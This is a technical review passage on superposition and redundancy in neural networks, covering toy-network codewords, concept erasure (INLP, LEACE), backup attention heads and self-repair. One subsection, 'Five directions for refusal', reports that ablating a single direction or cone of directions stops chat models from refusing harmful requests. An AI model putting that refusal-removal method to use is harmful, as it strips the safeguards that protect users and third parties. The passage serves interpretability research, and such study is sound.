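The output weights, or decoder, must reconstruct 100 outputs from 50 neuron values. No matrix can do this exactly, because many different inputs produce the same values. A pseudoinverse is the matrix that returns the input with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit. In the earlier example of three vectors in the plane, the activation vector (1, 0) could come from the first feature at strength 1, or from the other two at strength −1 each. The pseudoinverse gives 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, which has a smaller sum of squares than either. Multiplying by 3/2 gives the familiar readouts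 of 1, −1/2 and −1/2.

The trained decoder is very close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. Replacing the decoder with the pseudoinverse raises the loss by only 15 percent. Because the codewords overlap little, the decoder in effect reads each feature from the neurons that encode it.

The outputs are consistently too low. A feature that should produce 1 produces about 0.81. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a response to interference, since a smaller output also leaks less into the many outputs that should be zero. Shrinking the outputs reduces the signal along with the interference, so it isn't error correction.

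The network has 10,000 weights, but a far shorter description captures most of what it does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the codewords, set all the large input weights to one value and all the small ones to a second value, and used a pseudoinverse with a single scale factor as the decoder. After they fitted the two values and the scale factor, the loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. They then replaced the learned codewords with artificial ones of five neurons each.

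| Codewords | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 |
| Random, with every neuron in equally many codewords | 1.67 |
| Random, then adjusted to reduce overlaps | 1.36 |
| Equal use of neurons and reduced overlaps | 1.12 |
| The trained network's own | 1.13 |

To reduce the overlaps, they repeatedly exchanged neurons between two codewords and kept each exchange that did not increase the sum of the squared overlaps. The particular codewords that training finds evidently don't matter much, as long as they rarely collide. Even purely random codewords, which Hänni and colleagues use in their proofs, give a ratio much closer to the trained network's than to the obvious strategy's 28.

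The large weights vary from neuron to neuron for reasons that are not fully explained, and forcing them to be equal makes the network worse. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted weights to an artificial code that used every neuron equally, the weights varied almost as much as in the trained network.

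They consider their network an example of the codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed. The resemblance is fairly loose, since Hänni and colleagues' proofs concern ANDs of on-or-off features and this network computes ReLUs of continuous ones. The network is much better evidence for spreading than for correction, because spreading limits the worst errors, which a fourth-power loss penalizes most heavily.

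### How much comes from training

The codewords can't simply be left over from the random starting weights, because networks trained on squared error started from the same kind of weights and didn't produce them. But random weights do provide a good deal without any training.

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained 400 small networks and calculated how many features could be active at once before a linear readout with a threshold would, in the worst case, get at least one feature wrong. With 100 neurons and 200 features, networks trained on fourth-power error could handle six active features. Untrained random weights could handle four, and networks trained on squared error could handle only one.

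The advantage over random weights shrank as the networks grew, from 42 percent at 50 neurons to 18 percent at 400 on a continuous version of the same measure. Borobia and colleagues gave the largest networks no more training steps than the smallest, so they could not tell whether this reflects a real ceiling or too little training. If the trend continued, a code in a layer of several thousand neurons might look nearly random even if training had shaped it, and researchers who found such a code in a language model could not tell from its geometry alone why it was there.

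Borobia and colleagues also show that a popular measure of efficient geometry provides very little information. It compares the average interference between features with the theoretical minimum, and a ratio near 1 is supposed to indicate that training has found a good arrangement. But random codes also score almost 1, and so does a code that gives several features exactly the same direction, which makes them indistinguishable.

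### A network that works like a Bloom filter

A network can also learn codewords without the fourth power. In *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a small ReLU network on mixtures of a few tokens, each with a random positive strength. The network had to assign equal probability to each token in the mixture and none to any other. The vocabulary was much larger than the width of the residual stream, and the loss was the KL divergence between the target probabilities and the network's.

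A Bloom filter is a data structure that records which items are in a set, using less memory than a list. Each item has a hash, which is a fixed random selection of positions in a row of bits. Adding the item switches on the bits at those positions. Suppose "cat" has positions 1, 4 and 7, and "dog" has 2, 4 and 9. Adding both switches on 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. An item passes the membership check if all its bits are on. Items in the set always pass, but occasionally an item that was never added does too, such as "fish" with positions 1, 2 and 9.

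The trained network does something very similar. Its weights fall into two clearly separated groups, which define a hash for each token. Each token's hash is exactly the same in the input and output weights. At first, positions have larger values if two tokens share them or if they belong to a token with a high input strength. The hidden layer then gives all the positions in use nearly the same value. The output for each token depends on how many of its hash positions are in use. A token missing one position gets far less probability than one whose hash is complete.

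This flattening is the closest thing to error correction in the trained networks described so far, because it removes variation that the task doesn't need and keeps the information about which tokens are present. When the network fails, it fails as a Bloom filter would, by letting one extra token share the probability with the correct ones. In Gibson's analysis, overlap between the hashes of the input tokens helps, because fewer positions are on in total and other tokens are less likely to be covered by accident.

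Gibson's explanation of the network is incomplete because it predicts a less even distribution over the correct tokens than the network produces. Gibson also says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

### Cleaning up a noisy input

In January 2026 Dmitry Vaintrob, one of the researchers behind the universal AND, described a network trained to remove noise from its input, which neither of these tasks includes. The input is a long list of zeros with two or three ones, plus a small random number at every position, and the target is the same list without the noise. The hidden layer is narrower than the input and output. The largest example has 3,072 features and 1,024 neurons.

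Vaintrob made two choices to keep the task learnable and the theory manageable. Almost every output should be zero, so under squared error the network could do well by always returning zero. He reweighted the loss to prevent this. He also replaced the ReLU with the cube of the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x)³, which is nearly flat around zero and never exceeds 1. A signal of 1.5 becomes 0.74 and noise of 0.15 becomes 0.003, so the ratio between them grows from 10 to more than 200.

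The network's activation function already suppresses small deviations, so training only has to find weights that make use of this. The network is therefore not a fully independent test of error correction.

Vaintrob compared the weights of two networks with equal numbers of parameters, one with superposition and one without. When there were enough neurons to give each feature its own, the weights settled on just five values. When features outnumbered neurons, the weights formed similar clusters, with most near zero and the rest near a value slightly above 1 in magnitude. But the weights within each cluster varied, and the assignment of neurons to features looked random.

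Vaintrob attributes the scatter to frustration, the physics term for when the parts of a system have requirements that can't all be met. For example, if each pair of magnets in a triangle has lower energy when the two point in opposite directions, two magnets can do so, but the third must align with one of them. Similarly, any two features would interfere least if they shared no neurons, but there are too few neurons to keep all the features apart. A huge number of random-looking assignments of features to neurons are about equally good. In whichever one training reaches, some pairs of features overlap more than others, and the weights shift slightly to compensate. Uneven overlaps may also cause the unexplained variation in the weights of the fourth-power network.

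This account is preliminary, and Vaintrob did not publish the full theory with it. The weights also depend on the set-up. When the network used GELU, an activation function common in language models, and a softmax loss, it learned differently shaped clusters, and some of its neurons were no longer independent.

### From these tasks to a language model

A language model's training objective is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Because this objective penalizes large mistakes heavily, it is more like the fourth power or Gibson's loss than like squared error on a long list of numbers. But it applies only to the final output, so an error in a middle layer matters only as far as later layers pass it on. If those layers ignore small errors and amplify large ones, as a threshold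 does, training would push the middle layers to avoid large errors, but the experiments above have not shown this.

Whether features share neurons also depends on sparsity. In the original compressed-computation set-up, Bhagat and colleagues found that features shared neurons when they were active less than about 5 percent of the time. Above about 20 percent, the network gave half the features a neuron each and largely ignored the others. Moderate differences within the sparse range seem to matter less. When Borobia and colleagues doubled how often features were active, the networks' tolerance stayed the same at one width and fell slightly at another.

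The ratio of active features to neurons in the small networks is fairly realistic. They have two active features among 50 neurons, or 4 percent. Heimersheim and Mendel's rough figure of 100 active features, divided by the 3,072 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 small, gives about 3 percent. The bigger difference from real networks is that the toy features are independent and equally important. Real features vary greatly in how common and how useful they are, and a network might well give the important ones their own neurons and make the rest share.

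The neurons in a language model also read from a residual stream in which the features probably overlap already. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a version of this by compressing the 100 inputs into 50 dimensions before the neurons. The errors were still spread over all the features, but less evenly. With 1,000 features and 500 neurons, they found an even spread again. They didn't check for codewords in either case, and people had misunderstood the original model because its errors were evenly spread.

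Other trained networks only partly match the theory. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reports that a network trained on the universal AND differs from the sparse construction in key ways. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* studies a task closer to what language models do, recognising valid pairs of first and last names, and finds that the trained network only partly uses the handcrafted mechanism. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) adds that several mechanisms can work with far fewer neurons than features, so counting neurons can't establish which one a network has learned. The evidence is strongest for the fourth-power network, because researchers moved its codewords around and rebuilt the network from a simple description.

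Researchers have examined weights this closely only in networks with a single hidden layer, which don't have the build-up of errors that makes correction necessary in theory. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether a deeper network would learn anything like the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues.

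## What removal experiments show about duplicated features

Researchers can't yet take a language model apart weight by weight, as they have done with single-layer networks. Instead, they look for redundancy by erasing a direction from the activation vectors, or ablating a whole component, and checking whether the information or behaviour survives. It often does, as expected if the network held spare copies, but the same result can come from correlated features, changes of scale, or a component that had been counteracting the one they removed.

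### Thirty-five rounds to erase gender

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier to predict a property, strips every vector of the direction the classifier used, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats these steps until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer.

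The researchers tried the method on GloVe, a set of word vectors that predates transformers, using the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words. At first a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4 percent after ten rounds of removal and to 49.3 percent, no better than chance, after 35. Removing ten directions chosen by hand instead, from pairs such as "woman" and "man", left the accuracy at 80.7 percent. For biographies encoded by BERT, an early language model from Google, they trained 300 classifiers in turn. They concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions.

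For GloVe, Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words by their position along a single direction, the difference between "he" and "she", so that direction determines every label. The dozens of other directions that INLP found can only be correlates of it, not copies, perhaps because male-biased words include more sports terms and female-biased words more first names. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their method in much the same way, as finding further directions that correlate with the same labelling.

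### Erasing a concept in one step

Three years later, Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that the many rounds are unnecessary. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every class. A linear classifier's average score for a class depends only on that class's average vector, so when those vectors are equal, every class gets the same average score. The proof covers convex losses, including the usual training losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score might still rank one class above the other more often than chance.

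Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For a property with two values, it removes at most one direction.

INLP can need more than one round even when a layer writes a feature only once. Suppose a layer writes gender by adding g = 1 or g = −1 to the first of two coordinates, and an unrelated feature adds the same random amount n to both. The vector is then (g + n, n). The best readout is the first coordinate minus the second, which equals g. INLP removes this direction, (1, −1), but the sum of the coordinates, g + 2n, survives. If n follows a standard normal distribution, the sign of the sum still matches the gender 69 percent of the time, so INLP needs another round. LEACE uses the same readout but subtracts g from the first coordinate only, which leaves (n, n), the vector the layer would have had without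 writing gender.

INLP can also undercount copies of a feature. Suppose three coordinates each contain a readable copy of gender plus independent noise. The best classifier averages all three, so removing that one direction erases gender from all of them. The number of rounds is therefore not a reliable measure of the number of copies. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one projection, along the difference between the class averages, removed gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

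The extra rounds also damage the vectors. Belrose and colleagues used INLP and LEACE to remove information about 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the 768-dimensional vectors of BERT's smaller version. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still do better than guessing.

Because LEACE removes so little, Belrose and colleagues could apply it to the input of every layer in each language model. The table gives the models' prediction error in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. The last column gives the error of a baseline that predicts text using only how common each token is.

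| Model | Intact | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Erasing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the damage comes from losing part-of-speech information rather than a few dimensions. The models clearly use this information, but this experiment can't show whether they store one copy or several, because LEACE erases every linearly readable copy at once, then again at the next layer. The amount of damage also depends on how cleanly the method erases. An older one-step method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features raised LLaMA 7B's error to 3.24.

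The results are harder to interpret when a property is erased at only one layer. In BERT, erasing part of speech had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, although linear classifiers predict part of speech best from earlier layers. Either the model makes little use of the information in those earlier layers, or later layers recompute it from what remains. Training a new classifier on the layers after the erasure would help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the information had come back.

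A nonlinear trace of the feature might remain. If all the female words lay at the two ends of a line and all the male words in the middle, the two groups would have the same average, but a pair of thresholds would still separate them. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran their 35 rounds on GloVe, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85 percent accuracy, though another kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance. Transformer layers are also nonlinear, so they could in principle use such a trace.

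Erasing a property across a whole data set can also leave it readable within part of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender might still be readable among nurses even if it is unreadable across all professions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same distinction for LEACE. If the difference between women and men points one way among nurses and the opposite way among engineers, the two differences cancel in the overall averages. A classifier trained on nurses alone would still find gender, but the information it found would not be a second copy.

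### Five directions for refusal

Researchers can often stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests by ablating a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) asked whether there is only one such direction. They searched for cones, which are sets of vectors formed by adding a few orthogonal basis vectors with non-negative weights. They optimised each cone so that every direction inside it would control refusal. To check, they drew 256 vectors from a cone, ablated each one and measured how often harmful requests then succeeded. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

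Ablating a single one of the five directions is enough to stop the model from refusing. If the directions were redundant copies, each sufficient for refusal, the model would go on refusing with the remaining four.

The cones might still come from one underlying direction. Five orthogonal vectors can each have an overlap of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the same direction. Ablating one of the five would then remove a fifth of the readout along that direction. So a single refusal direction could explain a five-dimensional cone if losing a fifth of the signal were enough to stop the model from refusing. That mechanism would be very delicate, so it seems likelier that refusal depends on several directions together. Even so, orthogonal directions need not be independent, since later layers can combine them nonlinearly. The search also accepts any direction that works, which could include some the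 model mainly uses for something else.

### Attention heads that take over

Experiments on components come closer to showing real backups. A transformer's two main kinds of component are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which contain the neurons and process each position separately. At the end, the network computes a score called a logit for every token and converts these scores into probabilities.

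The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that three attention heads help write this name to the output, and that other heads do so when researchers ablate those three.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) revisited this case with stricter controls in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Ablating the three main heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main and backup heads together had 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

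A rise in the backups' output doesn't prove that the rise kept the margin up. Gong and colleagues therefore ablated the main heads and froze the backups, forcing them to produce the same outputs as in the intact network. The margin dropped by 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution had risen, so other parts of the network probably responded in turn.

They also tested whether any equally damaging ablation would make the same backup heads more important. They measured how much each head's importance grew after they removed three others. When they removed the three main heads, a known backup grew more in importance than a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. When they removed sets of three that did similar damage at a similar depth, the figure was about 40 percent, slightly worse than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of the three main heads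 in particular.

Larger models behave similarly, though less tidily. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation). In their examples, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the right answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. On average, the compensation was only partial.

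Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, used a less drastic intervention than ablating an entire layer and a broader kind of text than factual statements. They ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary training text, with up to a million tokens for each model. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied enormously from token to token, and sometimes the logit even rose after an ablation.

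### A change of scale that looks like repair

Rushing and Nanda found that part of this self-repair doesn't come from heads or neurons at all. Before it computes the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. This step is called normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, because the outputs of different components tend to point in similar directions. The network then divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream grows. If r is the old divisor divided by the new one, L is the original logit and D is the change in the head's direct contribution, then

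change in logit = (r − 1)·L + r·D

Suppose L is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the divisor shrinks by about 2 percent, so that r = 1.02. The logit gains 0.30 from the rescaling and loses 0.51 from the head's removal, a net change of −0.21. The rescaling alone offsets more than half of the loss, which can look like repair even though nothing has replaced what the head computed.

To isolate the effect of normalisation, researchers can freeze every later component at its original output and run the network twice, once with the divisor from before the ablation and once with the divisor from after it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30 percent of self-repair. How often the divisor shrinks depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most, the divisor shrank about 91 percent of the time under resample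 ablation and every time when they set the head's output to zero.

The known backups in GPT-2 small pass this test. Rescaling had obscured the difference between them and the other heads, but when Gong and colleagues fixed the divisors at their original values, the backups kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero.

### Taking off the brake

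A later component can also reduce the effect of an ablation without holding a copy of what was removed. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and a later neuron subtracts half of what the head adds, so the net contribution is 1. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 1, although the head's direct contribution falls by 2. By Rushing and Nanda's definition, the network has repaired half of the loss. But it has lost the head's signal, and no later layer can recover the name from the neuron.

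Researchers have found several such brakes. One attention head in GPT-2 small suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict. Removing the main heads weakens the prediction of "Mary", so this head suppresses "Mary" less. McGrath and colleagues saw late MLP layers in Chinchilla counteract the attention layers in roughly the same proportion before and after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda traced similar behaviour to a few neurons, which differ from prompt to prompt.

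In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair in general works this way. They gave four chat models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They adjusted the signal of these core neurons in steps instead of ablating them. A dose of λ = 1 is the normal value, λ = 0 lies midway between the values for the true and the false statement, and λ = −1 swaps the two. They then measured each later direction's contribution E to the correct verdict.

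A dormant backup that switches on after a failure should contribute nothing at first and then start to rise at some dose. A brake should respond in proportion all the way, along a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here γ is negative for a brake, and "own" is the contribution when the core neurons carry no information about the answer. Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a typical error of 9 percent of the response range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit equally well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads they could reach also followed the line, all with negative slopes.

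This seems to contradict Gong and colleagues, who describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. But the eight backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact network, so as a group they were never fully dormant. If the ablation counts as λ = 0, a line with a slope of −1.11 and an "own" term of 1.68 passes through both of their measurements. Two points can't confirm a line, but they show that a component can have a negative slope without opposing the answer in the intact network.

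The "own" term matters more for redundancy than the slope does. It is zero for the neuron that subtracts half, because that neuron's only input is what the head wrote. The backups still write the correct name when the main heads are removed, so they must get it from elsewhere in the prompt. Some of the directions that Ahmad and colleagues studied also have another source. In one of the four models, the line failed on new doses until they let the "own" term differ between true and false statements. That difference reflects information that reaches a direction by other routes. Self-repair can therefore be partly the loss of suppression and partly a real second source, even in a single component.

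*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these contributions in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, dividing repair into the release of suppression, increased contributions from all other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation. After the researchers ablated ten heads that retrieve the answer, the other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. When they ablated twenty or more, these components supplied at least twice as much as the release of suppression. The paper's category of backup is broad, since it includes surviving retrieval heads as well as components that had been inactive. Repair also occurred when the researchers stored the retrieval heads of Pythia 410M at very low precision, so it doesn't require removing a component outright.

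Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response to normalisation, while Rushing and Nanda suggest 30 percent. The estimates probably differ because the interventions do. Swapping a neuron's value for the one it has on the opposite statement does not necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas removing a head usually does.

A brake acts linearly, so it reduces a small false signal and a large real one by the same proportion. It therefore doesn't perform the kind of error correction that matters for superposition, which has to remove the small signal and let the large one through.

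### Correlated data and the response to damage

Correlations in the data best explain why INLP found so many directions. If most nurses in a set of biographies are women, a classifier can guess gender from a model's representation of professions, which the model needs anyway. When Ravfogel and colleagues listed the words their erasure affected most, "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" came first, but other words on the list seemed unrelated to gender. A model trained on such data would contain many directions that predict gender even if it had stored gender only once.

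One can test this with biographies that break the correlation between gender and profession, such as those of male nurses and female engineers. A direction that detects gender only through profession should fail on them, while a true copy of the gender feature should still work. Adding a small vector along each direction would then show whether later layers use it as gender information. Counting the directions from which a classifier can read gender doesn't show whether they are true copies or whether later layers use them.

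The backup heads, however, changed their behaviour because the network's intermediate results changed, not because of correlations in the data. Gong and colleagues used the same prompt before and after removing the main heads, so any correlations in it stayed the same.

Rushing and Nanda offer a possible reason for this repair, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer slightly improves the network's current guess. If an earlier head has already made "Mary" very likely, later heads have little to add, but they have more to add if that head is missing. Repair would then be a side effect of how the network makes predictions, and wouldn't require a component whose purpose is to replace another. Rushing and Nanda call their evidence preliminary. Repair of this kind makes up for a large shortfall in a prediction, which could be called error correction in the everyday sense, but it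 doesn't remove small amounts of interference.

### Accidental overlap and surplus capacity

Some redundancy could date from the start of training. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) mention a 2023 proposal by Victor Lecomte and colleagues that neurons can come to represent several features incidentally, even when there is no shortage of neurons. This is plausible because if each of 100 features starts at a random one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features will share a neuron by chance, even though 100 neurons would be enough to keep them apart. Training could then strengthen these initial links between features and neurons.

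This is a better explanation of why one neuron may serve several features than of why one feature should use several neurons. For that to happen, random weights would have to give several neurons or heads a slight tendency towards the same function, and training would have to strengthen them all. This could well happen with attention heads, since every head that writes "Mary" reduces the loss a little until the prediction is nearly certain. But random weights are not enough on their own, since the small networks trained on squared error also started with them and did not develop spread codes.

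A network with more heads than it needs can easily keep duplicates, because nothing in the usual training loss penalises two heads for doing the same thing. Bereska and colleagues measured unused space in a transformer that a compiler had produced from a short program for reversing a sequence. It had 45 dimensions, but by their measure the task needed only about 12. Networks they trained on the same task ended up with about 12 as well. The compiler did not add the extra dimensions to protect against errors, so spare dimensions alone are not evidence of protection.

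A language model, though, can have plenty of capacity in one place and little in another. Space in the residual stream is scarce, so a second copy of a feature along a new direction would interfere with other features. A second head that writes along the same direction adds much less interference. Surplus capacity therefore explains duplicate heads better than duplicate directions. If larger models had more usable spares, they might also withstand damage better. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* argues that compression hurts larger language models more than smaller ones, which is hard to reconcile with that prediction. However, compression disturbs many components at once and may damage the spares too.

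### Dropout and other training noise

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step, so a network trained with it performs better if it represents each feature in several places. With a dropout rate of 0.5, a feature stored in one neuron is missing half the time, but a feature copied across five independently dropped neurons is missing entirely only about 3 percent of the time. Marshall and Kirchner found that dropout makes networks encode features more redundantly. This redundancy protects against errors that the training procedure introduces, which would arise even in a network without superposition.

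Bereska and colleagues measured what dropout does to the number of features. They trained an SAE on a layer, worked out each SAE direction's share p of the total activation, and computed the number of effective features as

F = exp(−Σ p·ln p)

Four directions with equal shares give F = 4. If one direction has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, F is about 1.2. An SAE can use a single direction to represent neurons that always fire together, so extra copies don't necessarily raise the count.

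Bereska and colleagues used small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons, whose task was to classify the number of ones in several short strings of bits as odd or even. As the dropout rate rose, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50 percent, and it fell most in the narrow networks. The researchers suggest that each feature takes up more neurons under dropout, which leaves room for fewer features.

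Dropout would then increase redundancy while reducing superposition, which fits the greater losses in narrow networks. But Bereska and colleagues inferred the redundancy and did not measure it in this experiment. Accuracy also fell as the dropout rate rose, so the networks may simply have learned less. Comparing networks with equal accuracy and counting how many neurons each feature uses would show which explanation is right. Bereska and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

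Dropout can't be the whole explanation for self-repair, because self-repair occurs in Chinchilla, a model DeepMind trained without dropout or any method that randomly switches off layers. A component that acted only when another had failed would never have improved a prediction during training, so training could not have shaped it for that role. The layers that compensate must normally do something else useful.

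Other kinds of noise remain possible causes. Every training run uses random batches of text, and a network in superposition produces interference on every input, with or without dropout. Interference could have pushed Chinchilla towards redundancy, but the Hydra effect is poor evidence that it did. Removing a whole attention layer is a much larger disturbance than the small errors interference causes, and a mechanism that compensates for a missing layer may not be able to remove those errors.

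## Explanations of why some directions are more sensitive

Perturbing an activation vector tests for error correction more directly than removing a whole layer does, because researchers can make the perturbation as small as the errors that interference causes. However, several other explanations also predict that feature directions are sensitive, and some of them require neither error correction nor superposition.

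### Thresholds on readouts

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that replacing a GPT-2 activation vector with an SAE's imperfect reconstruction of it changed the model's predictions much more than moving the vector the same distance in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) write in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the result puzzled interpretability researchers. Jake Mendel, one of the researchers behind the universal AND construction, suggested an explanation in a comment, but said he had thought about it for less than ten minutes.

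Mendel assumes that later layers respond to an activation vector only through its readouts and ignore interference, perhaps by treating every readout below a threshold as zero. A random push is nearly orthogonal to every readout direction, so it changes thousands of readouts slightly, and the thresholds filter out these changes. A push along a feature direction puts most of its change into a few readouts and can raise one of them above its threshold. Mendel therefore expected the effect of equally long pushes from a real activation vector to spike along the feature directions.

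An SAE with the right directions but slightly wrong strengths would make errors along exactly these spikes. Mendel was less sure what to expect of a real SAE, which must learn directions and strengths together. Gurnee replied that random pushes varied more in their effect than the argument implied, so the full explanation was probably more complicated.

This example, with invented numbers, illustrates how large the spikes could be. Suppose the activation vector has 768 dimensions and later layers use 25,000 readouts, each along a random unit vector f. Every readout starts at zero and has no effect on later layers until it reaches 3. A push of length L along a unit vector u changes the readout along f by L·(u·f).

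- A push along one feature changes its readout by L, so it crosses the threshold at length 3.
- An equal mix of two orthogonal features changes each readout by L/√2, so both cross at 3√2, or about 4.2.
- A random push changes a typical readout by L/√768, or 0.036L. The largest of 25,000 such changes is about four times the typical one, so the first readout crosses at a length of about 20.

The spikes are also broad. A push at an angle θ to a feature crosses the threshold at a length of 3/cos θ, so a push at 60 degrees still crosses at 6. A researcher who knows a feature's direction only roughly should still see a response at a much shorter length than for a random push.

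Mixing more features weakens the effect. If a push of length L combines k orthogonal features equally, each of their readouts changes by L/√k and crosses its threshold when L reaches 3√k. With 100 features, all 100 readouts cross at length 30. The other 24,900 readouts respond as they would to a random push. The first of them crosses at a length of about 20, and about 70 have crossed by length 30.

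The 100-feature push is therefore no more sensitive than a random push when sensitivity is measured by the length at which the first readout crosses. If the output changes only after 150 readouts have crossed, the 100-feature push changes it at length 30 and the random push at about 33. The features in a mix cross at a shorter length than a random push's first crossing only if the mix contains fewer than about 45 features.

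This complicates a prediction by Heimersheim and Mendel. They pushed one real activation vector towards another and expected an early response, because the difference between two such vectors should involve only about 200 features. The push would weaken or switch off about half of those. If all 200 were equally strong, the new ones would cross at 42, much later than with a random push.

The prediction can still hold, because real features are unlikely to be equally strong. If one feature in a mix of 100 is ten times as strong as each of the others, it crosses at 4.2. If it is three times as strong, it crosses at about 10. So whether the difference between two real activation vectors should be a sensitive direction depends on how unequal its components are and how many crossings it takes to change the output.

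The calculation also assumes that later layers read a feature along the direction in which earlier layers write it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the two directions can be almost orthogonal, though they must nearly coincide if both vectors have lengths close to 1. If they are 60 degrees apart, the readout vector must have length 2 to recover the right value. A push along the writing direction still crosses the threshold at length 3, but a push along the reading direction crosses it at 1.5, and a random push crosses it at about 10 instead of 20. A difference of averages between two sets of prompts estimates the writing direction, so it might miss the most sensitive direction.

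### The same order in a small network

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried such pushes on a network with known features, a version of Vaintrob's noise-removing network with 8,192 features and 1,024 neurons. They drew the weights at random from −1, 0 and 1 and adjusted only an input scale and an output scale. They measured how long a push had to be to move the output by a set amount. The required length was about 4.1 and 4.3 for two single features, 4.70 for an equal mix of the two, and 5.93 for a random direction.

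The order matches the threshold calculation, but the gaps are far smaller. A random push had to be only about 1.4 times as long as a feature push, compared with nearly seven times in the calculation. The gaps are probably smaller because a network in superposition has too few neurons to give each of the 25,000 readouts its own threshold, as the calculation does.

In the small network, each feature connects to about a tenth of the neurons. A feature push of length L therefore changes the input to about 102 neurons by L and doesn't affect the rest, while a random push changes the input to every neuron by about 0.32L. So even if the neurons had a perfectly sharp threshold at a fixed input, the feature push would typically change the inputs it affects by only about three times as much as the random push. The gap narrows further because this network's activation function is smooth and a random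 push changes some neurons' inputs by more than the typical amount. Spreading features over many neurons may reduce interference, but it also makes single features harder to distinguish from random directions.

### Why redundancy alone does not predict sensitivity

The thresholds produce spikes that extra copies of a feature can flatten. Suppose a network holds three copies of a feature along orthogonal directions, and later layers use the median of the three readouts. A push along one copy's direction changes only one of the three values, so the median stays the same no matter how large the push is. Likewise, disturbing a component should have less effect if a backup can take over from it.

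Averaging has a milder effect. Suppose two copies of a feature lie along orthogonal directions f and g, and the threshold of 3 applies to the average of their readouts. A push along f must then reach length 6 to cross the threshold, while a push along an equal mix of f and g crosses it at about 4.2. The mix is therefore more sensitive than either direction alone, the reverse of the result for two different features.

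If later layers always average f and g, the two can reasonably be described as parts of a single feature direction, (f + g)/√2, rather than as separate copies. Even so, a researcher who finds only f would underestimate how sensitive the network is to the feature.

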